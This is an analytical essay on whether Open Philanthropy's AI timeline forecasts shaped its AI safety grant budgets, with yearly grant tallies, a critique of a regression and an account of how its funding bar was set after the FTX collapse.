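Open Philanthropy had already decided to prioritise AI, but it was holding back from a large increase in giving. Early in 2017 Karnofsky wrote that the organisation should think harder about how to weigh its worldviews before raising its annual giving much further. The worldview investigations programme was one result, and *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* described its subject as "debatable views we hold". The plans for 2020 still held giving at its current level while this work continued. The programme therefore began with a belief the organisation already held, while the size of future budgets was still undecided.

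Cotra's own account of her project fits this. She had never really thought about AI timelines until Karnofsky's 2016 post made her take early transformative AI seriously. Over the next few years she learned from him and the technical advisers that many of the advisers shared a simple argument. One could calculate roughly how much computation it would take to train a model the size of a human brain, and someone would be able to afford that much within a couple of decades. So anyone who thought it moderately likely that such a model could be transformative should also think transformative AI moderately likely within that time. Cotra found the comparison with the brain appealing, and did not think that the people who confidently rejected it had strong arguments.

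She began to examine the argument in mid-2019 and became more sceptical. Even if a brain-sized model would be enough, the amount of computation needed to train it could vary enormously, and the advisers had different versions of the calculation in mind. These differences became the separate anchors in her report. She also found the idea of a horizon length plausible, which pushed her dates later. When she circulated a draft, several readers told her she was giving too little weight to short and medium horizons, and she raised those weights. Some of these readers themselves expected AI to take a long time, so the push back towards the house view did not come only from enthusiasts.

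Cotra's account is the best evidence that she did not simply write up a conclusion her employer wanted. She started from the advisers' argument, found it weaker than they had thought, and published a forecast that put about half its probability after 2050. But her test was not independent. Amodei had helped form the 2016 estimate and was also one of the advisers whose conversations led to her project. She also chose the weights behind her result by judgement, after reading Karnofsky's figure and hearing colleagues' reactions.

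### The same odds five years later

Karnofsky published a new set of odds in November 2021, when Open Philanthropy had released three of the four reports. He quoted them in 2025, in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, and said they also broadly described his views for several years before 2021.

| | May 2016 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | At least 10% | At least 10% |
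| Floor he thought hard to dispute | 1% | 10% |
| By 2060 | No figure | 50% |
| By 2100 | No figure, though "quite plausibly more than 100 years away" | Two in three |

The first row suggests that the reports did not change how likely Karnofsky thought early AI was, and his own recollection supports this. If the budget depended only on that estimate, the timeline reports gave him no reason to change the budget.

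But "at least 10%" is a lower bound, so the actual estimate could have risen from 12% to 25% without any change in the published figure. In 2021 Karnofsky said he could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40% or 50%. By then, five of the 20 years had also passed without transformative AI. If the chance had been equal in every year, a forecaster who gave 10% in 2016 should have given about 8% by 2021, so keeping the figure at 10% implied a small increase.

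Private beliefs may also have differed from public ones. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. By this account, the speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so openly, because they feared attracting people who would see that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This account deserves little weight because it is one person's memory of an event nobody else has described in detail.

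The second row matters more for the reports. In 2016 Karnofsky was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. In 2021 he said he would have a hard time seeing where anyone below 10% was coming from. His confidence had probably grown, but the two statements are worded differently, and in 2016 he already saw no solid justification for going below 10%. The 2021 statement is also odd because Davidson had estimated 8% by 2036 in his priors report eight months earlier, even allowing for his slightly harder target and his omission of most of the evidence about AI.

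Greater confidence in an estimate could affect a budget even if the estimate stayed the same. Someone who puts the chance at 10% but suspects it may be 1% has a reason to move slowly and fund things that would be useful either way, such as university centres. Once 1% looks unlikely, that person has a better case for spending heavily on AI and can explain it to colleagues who were not in the 2015 conversations.

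The reasons behind the figure had also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky gave little weight to comparisons between computers and brains, and relied on his friends' list of open problems. By 2021 a detailed comparison with the brain was one of his main reasons. Two lines of evidence may have led to the same conclusion, or the conclusion may have been fixed and only the argument for it improved. Cotra's period of scepticism favours the first reading, since she was clearly willing to report that the advisers' argument was weaker than it looked. The second is harder to dismiss for Karnofsky, who had already committed the organisation to AI and whose floor would have stayed at 10% under either forecast he was likely to believe.

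## How did AI spending move, year by year, around the publication dates?

While Karnofsky's published odds stayed the same between 2016 and 2021, Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose from roughly $10 million a year to between $77 million and $91 million. The rise was uneven, and each year's total depends a good deal on who counted and which grants they included.

### When staff could have used each report

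Roodman was reviewing a draft of Cotra's biological anchors report in April 2020, five months before she posted it. Colleagues could therefore have known her rough conclusions by that spring, so the report could have begun to affect grants in the second half of 2020.

The starting dates of Davidson's two 2021 reports are less certain. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had dealt with the funder in those years recalled that its worldview investigations usually took more than a year, and that expert review before publication was a slow part of the process. On that schedule, Davidson would have begun the priors report by early 2020, and colleagues could have read a draft of the growth report by the beginning of 2021.

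The takeoff report has the longest gap between a usable result and publication. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI recalled in the same discussion that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering comments and testing how robust the results were. According to Sevilla, the report was basically final well before ChatGPT came out. He was recalling this three years later, in a dispute about the funder's reputation, but he worked on the model himself. Cotra's August 2022 update, which apparently drew on an early version, also supports his account. Davidson's argument could therefore have influenced grants throughout 2022, although the public saw it only in January 2023.

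### The yearly totals

The AI figures up to 2023 are sums of grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in the funder's public database. From 2024 they are the funder's own totals for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training and recruiting people to work on AI safety. Most of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from this change of definition.

| Year | AI grants | All giving | AI share | The reports |
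|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | No figure | | |
| 2016 | $7–11 million | Over $100 million | Up to 11% | |
| 2017 | $43 million | No figure | | |
| 2018 | $4 million | No figure | | |
| 2019 | $64 million | About $200 million | 32% | Cotra starts biological anchors (May) |
| 2020 | $20 million | No figure | | Roodman reviews Cotra's draft (April); she posts it (September) |
| 2021 | $77–91 million | Over $400 million | 19–23% | Davidson publishes the priors report (March) and the growth report (June); his basic takeoff model exists by December |
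| 2022 | $72–119 million | Over $650 million | 11–18% | Davidson collects comments on the takeoff report and nearly finishes it |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Over $750 million | 6% | Davidson shares the takeoff draft (January) |
| 2024 | $168 million (new definition) | About $650 million | 26% | |
| 2025 | $351 million (new definition) | Over $1 billion | Up to 35% | |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected (new definition) | No figure | | |

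Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* reported total giving across all causes for 2021. Open Philanthropy reported the 2022 total a year later and the 2023 total in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported the 2025 total and said that giving had grown by more than 50% that year, which puts the 2024 total at about $650 million.

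The totals for all causes are rough too. Karnofsky and Berger wrote that the organisation had recommended over $400 million in 2021 and had announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations. That would leave about $100 million for everything else, and AI alone accounted for most of that, so some of the GiveWell money must have counted towards later years. A commenter on *Open Philanthopy’s allocation by cause area* noticed that a job advert listed a 2021 total of roughly $450 million, while the database contained only about $350 million. AI's share in 2021 was between 17% and 26%, depending on which total is used.

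The range for 2022 matters more because it determines whether AI grants rose or fell that year. The individual grants that the database dated to 2022 add up to about $72 million, while another tally reached $119 million. The lower figure is probably closer to correct. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a count from 2024, found $62 million of technical grants in 2022, excluding evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do). Adding the roughly $11 million of governance grants in the $72 million list brings that to about $73 million.

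The same two tallies differ by less for 2021. The $91 million comes from the tally that gave the higher figure for 2022, while working backwards from the published slope of a July 2022 regression gives about $77 million. The lower figures for both years also fit better with the cumulative total, which Open Philanthropy's page on the AI programme put at more than $450 million by spring 2025. The lower series leaves about $116 million for January 2024 to spring 2025. The higher one leaves about $55 million, barely more than technical research alone received in 2024.

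### Why the totals disagree

Open Philanthropy files each grant under one focus area, even when the grant serves several. In 2022 it put about $72 million under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", roughly as much as under AI. That $72 million included $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about advanced AI, while grants to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, were filed under AI. Nobody has worked out how much of the $72 million served AI safety, but if half of it did, counting that half would raise the 2022 AI total by about 50%.

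The AI label can also include too much. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* classifies all $55 million of the centre's launch funding as AI spending, although the centre (CSET) covers emerging technology and security more generally. When Open Philanthropy listed its AI governance grants in 2020, it selected them by motive instead of by label, so the list included scholarships and career advice.

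The yearly totals count large multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded. OpenAI's $30 million makes up more than two thirds of the 2017 total, and CSET's grant makes up 86% of the 2019 total. Spreading OpenAI's grant over three years at $10 million a year and CSET's over five years at $11 million a year gives totals of $23 million for 2017, $14 million for 2018, $30 million for 2019 and $31 million for 2020. Counted this way, spending was roughly flat from 2019 to 2020, the year of Cotra's report, instead of falling sharply.

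Sources can also assign the same grant to different years. Karnofsky and Berger list a major grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for research on trends in AI and computing, among the achievements of 2021. The database has a $13.3 million grant to MIT for AI trends research dated March 2022. These are probably the same grant, which would account for most of the gap between the two totals for 2021. The funder's own review put AI grants at about $11 million in 2016, while the database count is less than $7 million, presumably also because the two date some grants differently.

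Many grants are added to the database late or never, and the gap has grown. Berger wrote in March 2025 that the database offered an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) compiled yearly totals from the database. After a commenter reported that as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks might be missing, Jacco added estimates for unpublished grants and warned that the corrected years were no longer comparable with earlier ones.

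All of these problems affect the figures for 2024:

| Figure for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $11 million | Technical AI safety without evaluations, projected to the full year from the database |
| $28 million | All technical AI safety grants in the database by October |
| $46 million | Technical AI safety, from the funder's 2026 letter |
| About $50 million | Technical AI safety research projects, from Berger's 2025 review |
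| $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, from the funder's September 2026 post |

The first two rows come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which took a few hours to produce. It takes the grants with the AI label from Open Philanthropy's grant list, excludes those for policy and sorts the rest, mostly by name. The method is crude, but the results can be checked against that one list. It classed 68% of the $28 million, or about $19 million, as evaluations and benchmarks. Berger later put spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million for the whole year, so the database seems to have contained most of that programme by October.

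At the same monthly rate, $28 million by October becomes about $34 million by December, and late or unpublished grants could plausibly account for the other $12 million or so of the $46 million. The difference between $46 million and $168 million is about $122 million for security and fieldbuilding, most of which a count of technical research would exclude. Someone who read only the October count would have concluded that the funder was abandoning AI safety, when it was committing six times as much under a wider definition.

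The funder, Coefficient Giving, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it had committed $351 million in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024 on the same definition, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. According to the 2026 letter, technical grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $46 million to $157 million, so the rest of the portfolio grew more slowly, from about $122 million to $194 million.

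Outsiders who rely on the database see much less of this. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for public grant proposals, found $324 million for 2025 listed under Navigating Transformative AI, the fund that now handles AI grants, and another $85 million under a fund for catastrophic risks in general. By 1 November, the AI list for 2026 contained only $241 million. The missing grants included $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Manifund also saw the general fund's 2025 figure fall from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had changed the dates or labels of some grants.

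The 2026 total, like those for 2017 and 2019, includes multi-year grants, but on a larger scale. Redwood's money covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three. Most of the funder's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. A billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore not all be spent on research that year.

### What seven years of data can detect

In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), Vasco Grilo converted the 107 grants then labeled as AI to 2020 dollars, totaled them by year from 2015 to 2021, and fitted a straight line to the totals. The line rises by $9.3 million a year, with a standard error of $4.9 million, and accounts for about 42% of the variation between years.

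The p-value of the slope is 0.11, which means that if spending had no underlying trend, scatter this large would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about one time in nine. The slope is 1.9 times its standard error, below the 2.57 times needed for significance at the usual 5% level with seven points. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly change runs from a fall of $3 million to a rise of $22 million. Grilo writes in the summary that grants had grown with "confidence of 90 %", but that figure is one minus the p-value, rounded, not the probability that spending was on a rising path.

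Of course the funder gave more in 2021 than in 2015. What the seven totals cannot establish is whether a steady trend lay behind the increase, and a break in a trend is harder to establish than the trend itself. Take the six totals from 2015 to 2020, before any of the reports except Cotra's could have had much effect. A line through them predicts $46 million for 2021. The uncertainty of a prediction one year ahead is about $34 million, and with six points the multiplier for a 95% range is 2.78, so the upper limit is

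46 + 2.78 × 34 ≈ $140 million

The actual total was $77–91 million, close to double the prediction but still well inside the predicted range. This test could detect an effect only if Cotra's report had tripled AI spending within a year. Her forecast could justify at most a 50% rise in early spending, which is too small for the test to detect.

Spreading the large grants over their terms gives a more sensitive test. The spread totals for 2015 to 2020 lie close to a line that predicts about $38 million for 2021. The 2021 total is far higher, at $79–93 million, even after spreading an $11 million, five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. However, that total still includes the full value of the other large 2021 awards, including renewed support for CSET. Spreading them too would lower the 2021 total and raise the totals for later years. A jump in 2021 is likely, but its size is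 unknown.

The scatter comes from a few very large awards. Grilo tested the grant sizes and found that they could follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few awards are many times larger than the typical one. They did not fit a normal distribution, and he found no trend in the size of individual grants (p = 0.54).

Grilo also extended the trend. Allowing for inflation of 1.75% a year, he forecast $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. The AI fund's public list for 2025 comes to $324 million, three times his forecast for that year and already above his forecast for 2030. The scopes differ, since Grilo's total included governance but missed much of the fieldbuilding, while the funder's figure of $351 million includes fieldbuilding, with no mention of governance. But technical grants alone came to $157 million, about 50% more than he had forecast for everything. The scatter in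 his data would have allowed for about $230 million in 2025, so spending had clearly left the old trend by then. It did so at least two years after the last of the four reports.

### What followed each report

If any report was followed by a visible rise in spending, it was biological anchors. AI grants rose from $20 million in 2020, when Cotra posted her draft, to at least $77 million in 2021. Averaging pairs of years reduces the effect of CSET's grant. The average roughly doubled, from about $42 million a year in 2019 and 2020 to $75–105 million a year in 2021 and 2022.

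Open Philanthropy's other giving grew faster than its AI giving. In 2020 it planned to keep its total near the 2019 level of about $200 million. If it did, AI's share was about 21% in those two years and between 14% and 20% over the next two. Support for GiveWell's recommendations tripled from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, an increase nobody credits to Cotra's report. If the report had persuaded the funder to favour AI over other causes, AI's share should have risen, but on these figures it stayed level at best. The report could still have kept the share from falling further, but the totals provide no evidence that it did.

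The grants of 2021 also look like a continuation of earlier choices. Karnofsky and Berger name MIT, CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Redwood Research as the main recipients. Open Philanthropy had picked CSET before Cotra began her project, while Redwood was new. The MIT grant and a grant of nearly $2 million to Epoch AI in June 2022 paid for the sort of data on computing that forecasts like Cotra's need. Of all the grants, these two are the most likely to reflect the reports' direct influence, and they are a small part of the total.

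The priors report and the growth report came out three months apart and point in opposite directions, so yearly totals cannot separate their effects. On the lower count, AI grants fell after the priors report, from $77 million in 2021 to $72 million in 2022, but the drop is smaller than the MIT grant whose date is in doubt. There is also no sign of the shift towards AI that the growth report favoured. In 2022 total giving rose by about 60%, while AI's share fell from 19% to 11% on the lower count and from 23% to 18% on the higher one.

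The takeoff report, the strongest of the four arguments for spending more and sooner, is the hardest to reconcile with the spending record. In 2023, the first year after Davidson shared the draft, AI grants fell to about $46 million, or 6% of all giving, the lowest share in the table. The database was probably missing some of that year's grants, because *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* later counted $43 million in technical grants excluding evaluations, which would leave almost nothing for governance. But by that count, too, technical grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, then to a projected $11 million in 2024, a total drop of 83%. A stock market decline had already cut the donors' available assets in 2022, though total giving kept rising through 2023 while AI grants fell.

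The large increases in AI spending came in 2025 and 2026, two and three years after the takeoff report. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Both programmes roughly doubled in 2025, and AI's share of their combined grants barely changed, from 85% to 84%. This suggests a larger budget for catastrophic risks in general more than a shift within it towards AI. Jacco's quick breakdown of the database, made partway through 2025, is consistent with this. AI grants had grown while other long-term causes held about steady, so the extra money had not come from them.

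In its March 2026 letter, the funder warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might put their time into founding organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, it expected to give nearly three times as much as in 2025. It attributed the increase partly to shorter AI timelines and partly to new donors who might soon arrive.

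## When the funder had to set a budget, did it use the forecasts?

Grant totals don't show how Open Philanthropy decided what to spend, but there is a fairly full account of one decision. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist grants after its main donors' shares fell and another large funder collapsed. Its staff worked out a new funding bar over the following weeks, and Karnofsky (2023) described the method in January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. The description includes enough numbers to check, and none of them is a date for transformative AI.

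Open Philanthropy already had two ideas that could have tied its budget to a forecast. One was a rule for dividing money between causes, and the other was an estimate of the good its last grant would do.

### Dividing the money between causes

Open Philanthropy's policy, which it calls worldview diversification, was to put significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible, according to a 2016 post that Coefficient Giving still hosts. A funder that wants to do the most good could instead put everything into its best guess about what matters. Coefficient Giving's current explanation compares this to an investor who knows which share will do best and so has no reason to own any other. Open Philanthropy did not think it knew what mattered most. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares each bucket of money to a person with different values, who spends it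 on whatever serves those values best.

The rule leaves open how big each bucket should be. Cotra went through three possible answers in a podcast interview of January 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*:

- Give each worldview a share that matches how plausible it seems.
- Give everything to the worldview with the most at stake. That would nearly always be the longtermist one, because the future could contain so many more people than the present.
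- Give each worldview what it would have bargained for before anyone knew the facts, which Cotra called a fairness agreement. If a one-in-ten-million asteroid strike turned out to be the largest threat to humanity, the longtermist side would hand over most of its money, having been promised more in a dangerous world.

Cotra favoured a mixture, with perhaps a quarter of the money allocated under fairness agreements. Forecasts could affect the budget through these agreements. She suggested that an agreement made now could give the longtermist side more if AI risk proved larger, or easier to reduce, than currently thought. But the size of the increase would depend on what had been expected. Cotra's forecast of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was so close to Karnofsky's earlier minimum that it would hardly have counted as a surprise.

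Staff wanted the forecasts to help set budgets. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that around the start of 2019 Open Philanthropy hoped to expand towards its peak level of giving and needed to know which worldviews and causes should get most of the increase. AI timelines seemed to be about the most urgent factual question for that decision.

The planned longtermist share did not go up afterwards, though. In January 2018, before Cotra had started her project, Open Philanthropy expected to give longtermist causes at least 50% of all available capital. Five years later, after three reports, Karnofsky assumed 30% to 50% when he set the new bar. The figures are not quite comparable, because he called his assumption conservative and said that a longer review might still take the share above 50%. By the end of 2022, about 30% of the money allocated had gone to longtermist causes. If the reports had persuaded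 the funder to move capital towards AI and related causes, the change should have appeared in the planning assumption.

### The last dollar

Cotra had explained to Filan that the funding bar should equal the value of the last grant the funder will ever make. A funder that knew this value could approve every better grant and save the remaining money, which would determine both what to fund and how fast to spend.

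Open Philanthropy was already reasoning this way in 2016, when its "very tentative, unstable guess" was that its last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities that year, according to a post on Coefficient Giving's site. By 2020, Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta had built a simulation for the global health side that weighed spending against saving. It used estimates of how quickly opportunities get worse as yearly spending rises, how fast they disappear as the world improves, how fast other donors arrive and what the investments earn. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that the simulation informed a decision to give $100 million to GiveWell's charities.

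The longtermist side had nothing equivalent. Cotra said that a model like the global health one tends to recommend giving away a constant fraction of the money each year, which did not suit AI. She expected the best opportunities to be concentrated in the five or ten years before transformative AI. Earlier, there would be few people to fund and nobody would know what the problem looked like, and later, other funders would have put a lot of money into the field. A spending schedule based on that view would need a date for transformative AI, so Cotra's forecast could have been its main input. But her team was not building one. It was finding far fewer good grants than it wanted, so it only needed to know how much good its last dollar would do.

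Cotra based her first estimate on research to speed up vaccines and treatments for new diseases, not on AI. She chose it because she was looking for something that could absorb billions of dollars without returns falling much. If the spending gives the world a mature defence against pandemics in 2040 instead of 2041, it removes some fraction of one year's risk that an outbreak destroys humanity's future. She estimated the cost at about $200 trillion per world saved. At that price, a $10 million grant clears the bar if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by more than one in 20 million.

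This estimate did not change spending. Cotra said its purpose was to show that the longtermist side could use all the money if it got it, and she meant the figure to be conservative. By early 2021 she had started another estimate, which drew on her timelines work and assumed that ten AI interventions would each take a tenth of the money. Of Open Philanthropy's known plans, this came closest to calculating a funding bar from one of the four reports.

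Two years later Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, the ideal bar would come from an estimate of this kind. He had tried to produce one and had seen several other attempts, but none had given recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to overrule his more informal judgement. He thought the approach might still work, but that making it good enough would take much more time, which staff could better spend finding and assessing grants. He did not name the attempts, though Cotra's AI estimate is an obvious candidate.

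### How staff set the new bar

The staff began by ranking nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from the funder that had collapsed. To compare two grants, they asked which one they would make if they could make only one. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders. Sometimes they split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million for an organisation might rank far above the next.

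They then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out the cost of funding everything down to each tier. To judge what they could afford, they estimated the yearly spending that would use up the longtermist money in 20 to 50 years. They compared a few possible cut-offs and, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

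About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have been in tiers 1 to 4, and about 70% in tiers 1 to 5. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed. Haydn Belfield, a commenter, found 142 longtermist grants from the period in the grants database, worth about $235 million. On that total, roughly $94 million would have been in tiers 1 to 4, $70 million in tier 5 and $70 million below it.

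Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because many more good projects now needed money. This was still a change from early 2022, when he and Berger had aimed to double giving across all causes that year and triple it by 2025.

### What a forecast would have implied

Karnofsky supported the 20-to-50-year range with some arithmetic. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, he wrote, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, and 5.5% uses it up in about 50. The standard formula for a level yearly payment confirms this:

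share spent each year = r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the return and n the number of years. With r at 5%, the answer is 8.0% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50. The two are close because long horizons cost little. A pot that pays out 5.5% a year barely shrinks at first, and after 25 years it still holds about 77% of its original value.

The same formula can show what a funder would do if it wanted to spend everything before transformative AI arrives. The table below is an illustration, not an Open Philanthropy calculation. Its last column assumes a pot of $4 billion, a figure roughly inferred from two sources. Belfield's count implies spending of about $157 million a year, and Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. If he meant doubling from about $157 million, the 20-year pace of 8% of the pot was about $314 million a year, and the whole pot was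 about $3.9 billion.

| Years to spend everything | Source of the horizon | Share of initial capital a year | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Karnofsky's longer horizon | 5.5% | $220 million |
| 27 | Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 | 6.8% | $270 million |
| 20 | Karnofsky's shorter horizon, and Davidson's 2023 median of 2043 | 8.0% | $320 million |
| 17 | Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 | 8.9% | $350 million |
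| 10 | A funder who expects AI by 2033 | 13.0% | $520 million |

Cotra's 2020 median falls inside the range Karnofsky was already using, so adopting it as a deadline would not have changed the budget. Davidson's median is at the fast end of that range, and Cotra's later one is only slightly beyond it. Only a much shorter forecast would have pushed the budget clearly out of the range. The assumed longtermist share mattered more, since raising it from 30% to 50% makes the longtermist pot two thirds larger, while shortening the horizon from 50 years to 20 raises yearly spending by just under half.

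Karnofsky did not explain the 20-year figure. It coincides with Davidson's date, but Karnofsky's post does not support reading it as an AI timeline, and does not mention the takeoff report, whose draft Davidson shared the same month. The 50 years probably came from the donors. Cotra had told 80,000 Hours that staff usually planned over several decades because the donors wanted to spend down their money in their lifetimes.

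Actual spending was also well below every row of the table. If it could double before reaching 8% of capital a year, it was about 4%. That was less than the assumed return, so the capital would have kept growing if spending had stayed at that rate. Karnofsky expected the rate to rise. He assumed that good opportunities would grow faster than the capital for a few years, and that in the long run the funder would be on course to spend everything within about 20 years. Starting at 4%, annual spending would have to grow by about 8% a year to use up the capital in that time.

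### Why short timelines did not mean faster spending

Readers noticed the missing forecast. In the comments, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why the AI money should last 20 to 50 years when many people's timelines had shortened, and suggested planning for five to ten years. Robi Rahman added that it made no sense to set up 50 years of alignment research funding if AGI was 20 years away.

Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that a median forecast of transformative AI in well under 20 years would not obviously justify spending everything in under 20 years. The funder might want extra money for a "crunch time" close to transformative AI, when it would understand the situation much better. Even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason to hold money back. He said faster spending could still be right if the grants below the funding bar were good enough, but he and his colleagues had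 "eyeballed the stack rank" and did not think they were.

So Karnofsky had thought about timelines and decided that they did not settle the rate of spending, which depended instead on the quality of the next grants on the list. A commenter on Dickens's model had voiced a similar suspicion, that the funder paced its spending by the number of good projects it could find.

His argument for a reserve is reasonable, and Tristan Cook replied that his own models of optimal spending supported it when they allowed for a warning followed by a crunch. But in the model Cook built with Corlouer, the optimal rate for a median forecast of 2040 was still 8% to 18% a year, at least twice what the funder seems to have been spending.

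The funder also has to be able to spend its reserve during a takeoff. Davidson's median takeoff lasts three years. If the funder entered it with $4 billion, it would have to give away about $1.5 billion a year, more than nine times its rate in 2022, and find competent people to receive the money. If staff believed the three-year figure, they had a reason to build up organisations beforehand, by lowering its funding bar somewhat or giving more time to creating new grantees. Karnofsky's reply does not address this, although the report that raises the problem came from his own staff.

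### Did forecasts enter through the ranking?

A defender of the reports could say that they influenced the budget through the ranking of grants. The budget included no date for AI, but the people who ranked the grants had read the forecasts, talked to their authors and formed views about when AI would matter. Karnofsky says the ranking combined rough estimates of impact with grantmakers' intuitions, and roughly represented how much each grant reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe. Comparing an AI grant with a biosecurity grant on that scale requires some opinion about how likely dangerous AI is, and how soon it might arrive. Karnofsky made the comparisons between teams himself, and he had drawn on the reports for the odds he published in 2021.

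This is probably true to some degree. How much difference it made depends on how many grants were near the bar. Suppose the bar is 10 units of good per dollar, and the value of an AI grant is proportional to the chance of transformative AI by 2036. If a grantmaker's estimate of that chance goes from 10% to 15%, a grant worth 8 units rises to 12 and passes. A grant worth 5 rises to 7.5 and still fails, and one worth 20 would have passed anyway. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked how much the bar had gone up in terms of impact. Karnofsky could not say, because longtermist grants are hard to quantify, which was much of the reason for ranking them instead.

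There is some evidence that the forecasts did not have a large effect. A shorter timeline should change a ranking partly by changing what the ranker expects future grants to be worth, but Karnofsky doubted that differences of opinion about future opportunities had affected the rankings much. Five of the ten largest grants on Belfield's list were for AI and made up about two thirds of the ten grants' $129 million total, so a favourable ranking could have increased AI funding considerably. But recorded AI grants fell by about a third in 2023, on the lower count, in a year when Karnofsky expected longtermist funding as a whole to hold steady or grow. Missing database entries may account for part of the fall.

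Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranking, which would settle the question. Several grantees, including the heads of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, offered to let it reveal their tiers. Others objected that readers would take a judgement about one grant as a judgement of the whole organisation.

### Budgets since the reset

Later documents about spending discuss AI timelines more. In March 2025 Berger called it a "central (and open)" question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster now that timelines seemed to have shortened. He wrote that the answer depended in large part on whether the funder could find grants that would use the money well and quickly, which had also been Karnofsky's test. Berger thought spending on technical safety had been too slow. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants, and said the organisation had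 not updated its views fast enough as AI progress changed the returns to such work. That last error concerned returns rather than timelines, though the two may be hard to separate in practice.

A year later, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in a letter that the organisation had historically tried to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. This applies the last-dollar reasoning across causes. The chief executive proposed giving this method less attention as budgets grew, but acknowledged that some budget choices between worldviews were still zero-sum. The chief executive also wrote that AI giving was spread across many possible futures, and that the leadership had begun to pay more attention to short timelines.

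In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that Claire Zabel had set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates. This is the nearest thing to a method that uses timelines. It resembles the split between early and late scenarios in the toy model above, but the post doesn't give probabilities or shares of the money for either scenario.

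The post also reverses part of Karnofsky's argument for waiting. It argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The executive who wrote it had shortened her timelines because of rapid progress, coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and her daily use of AI. But Coefficient Giving was also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals that year, which did not require a forecast about AI.

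## What else moved AI safety money after 2022?

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy stopped making most new longtermist grants, Cotra began making its technical AI safety grants, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Davidson shared his takeoff draft two months later. The earlier events could also explain any later change in spending, and several were big enough to hide the draft's effect.

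### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder and head of FTX, launched a charitable fund called the Future Fund in February 2022. By one count, it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. That included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for work on alignment theory at Cornell. Open Philanthropy gave about $72 million in AI grants in all of 2022 by the lower count, so the Future Fund was giving at nearly the same monthly rate. The $32 million figure may be too high, because FTX may not have paid every grant in full.

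FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Some Future Fund grantees never received money they had already planned around, and many had to return what they had received since 11 August. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and had never taken any from it. Within days, though, it announced that it would have to raise its funding bar because it now had many more projects to choose from. It paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, but honored existing commitments and kept approving some urgent grants. It also invited affected Future Fund grantees in those fields to apply, and held them to the same standard as other applicants. The pause ended in January 2023.

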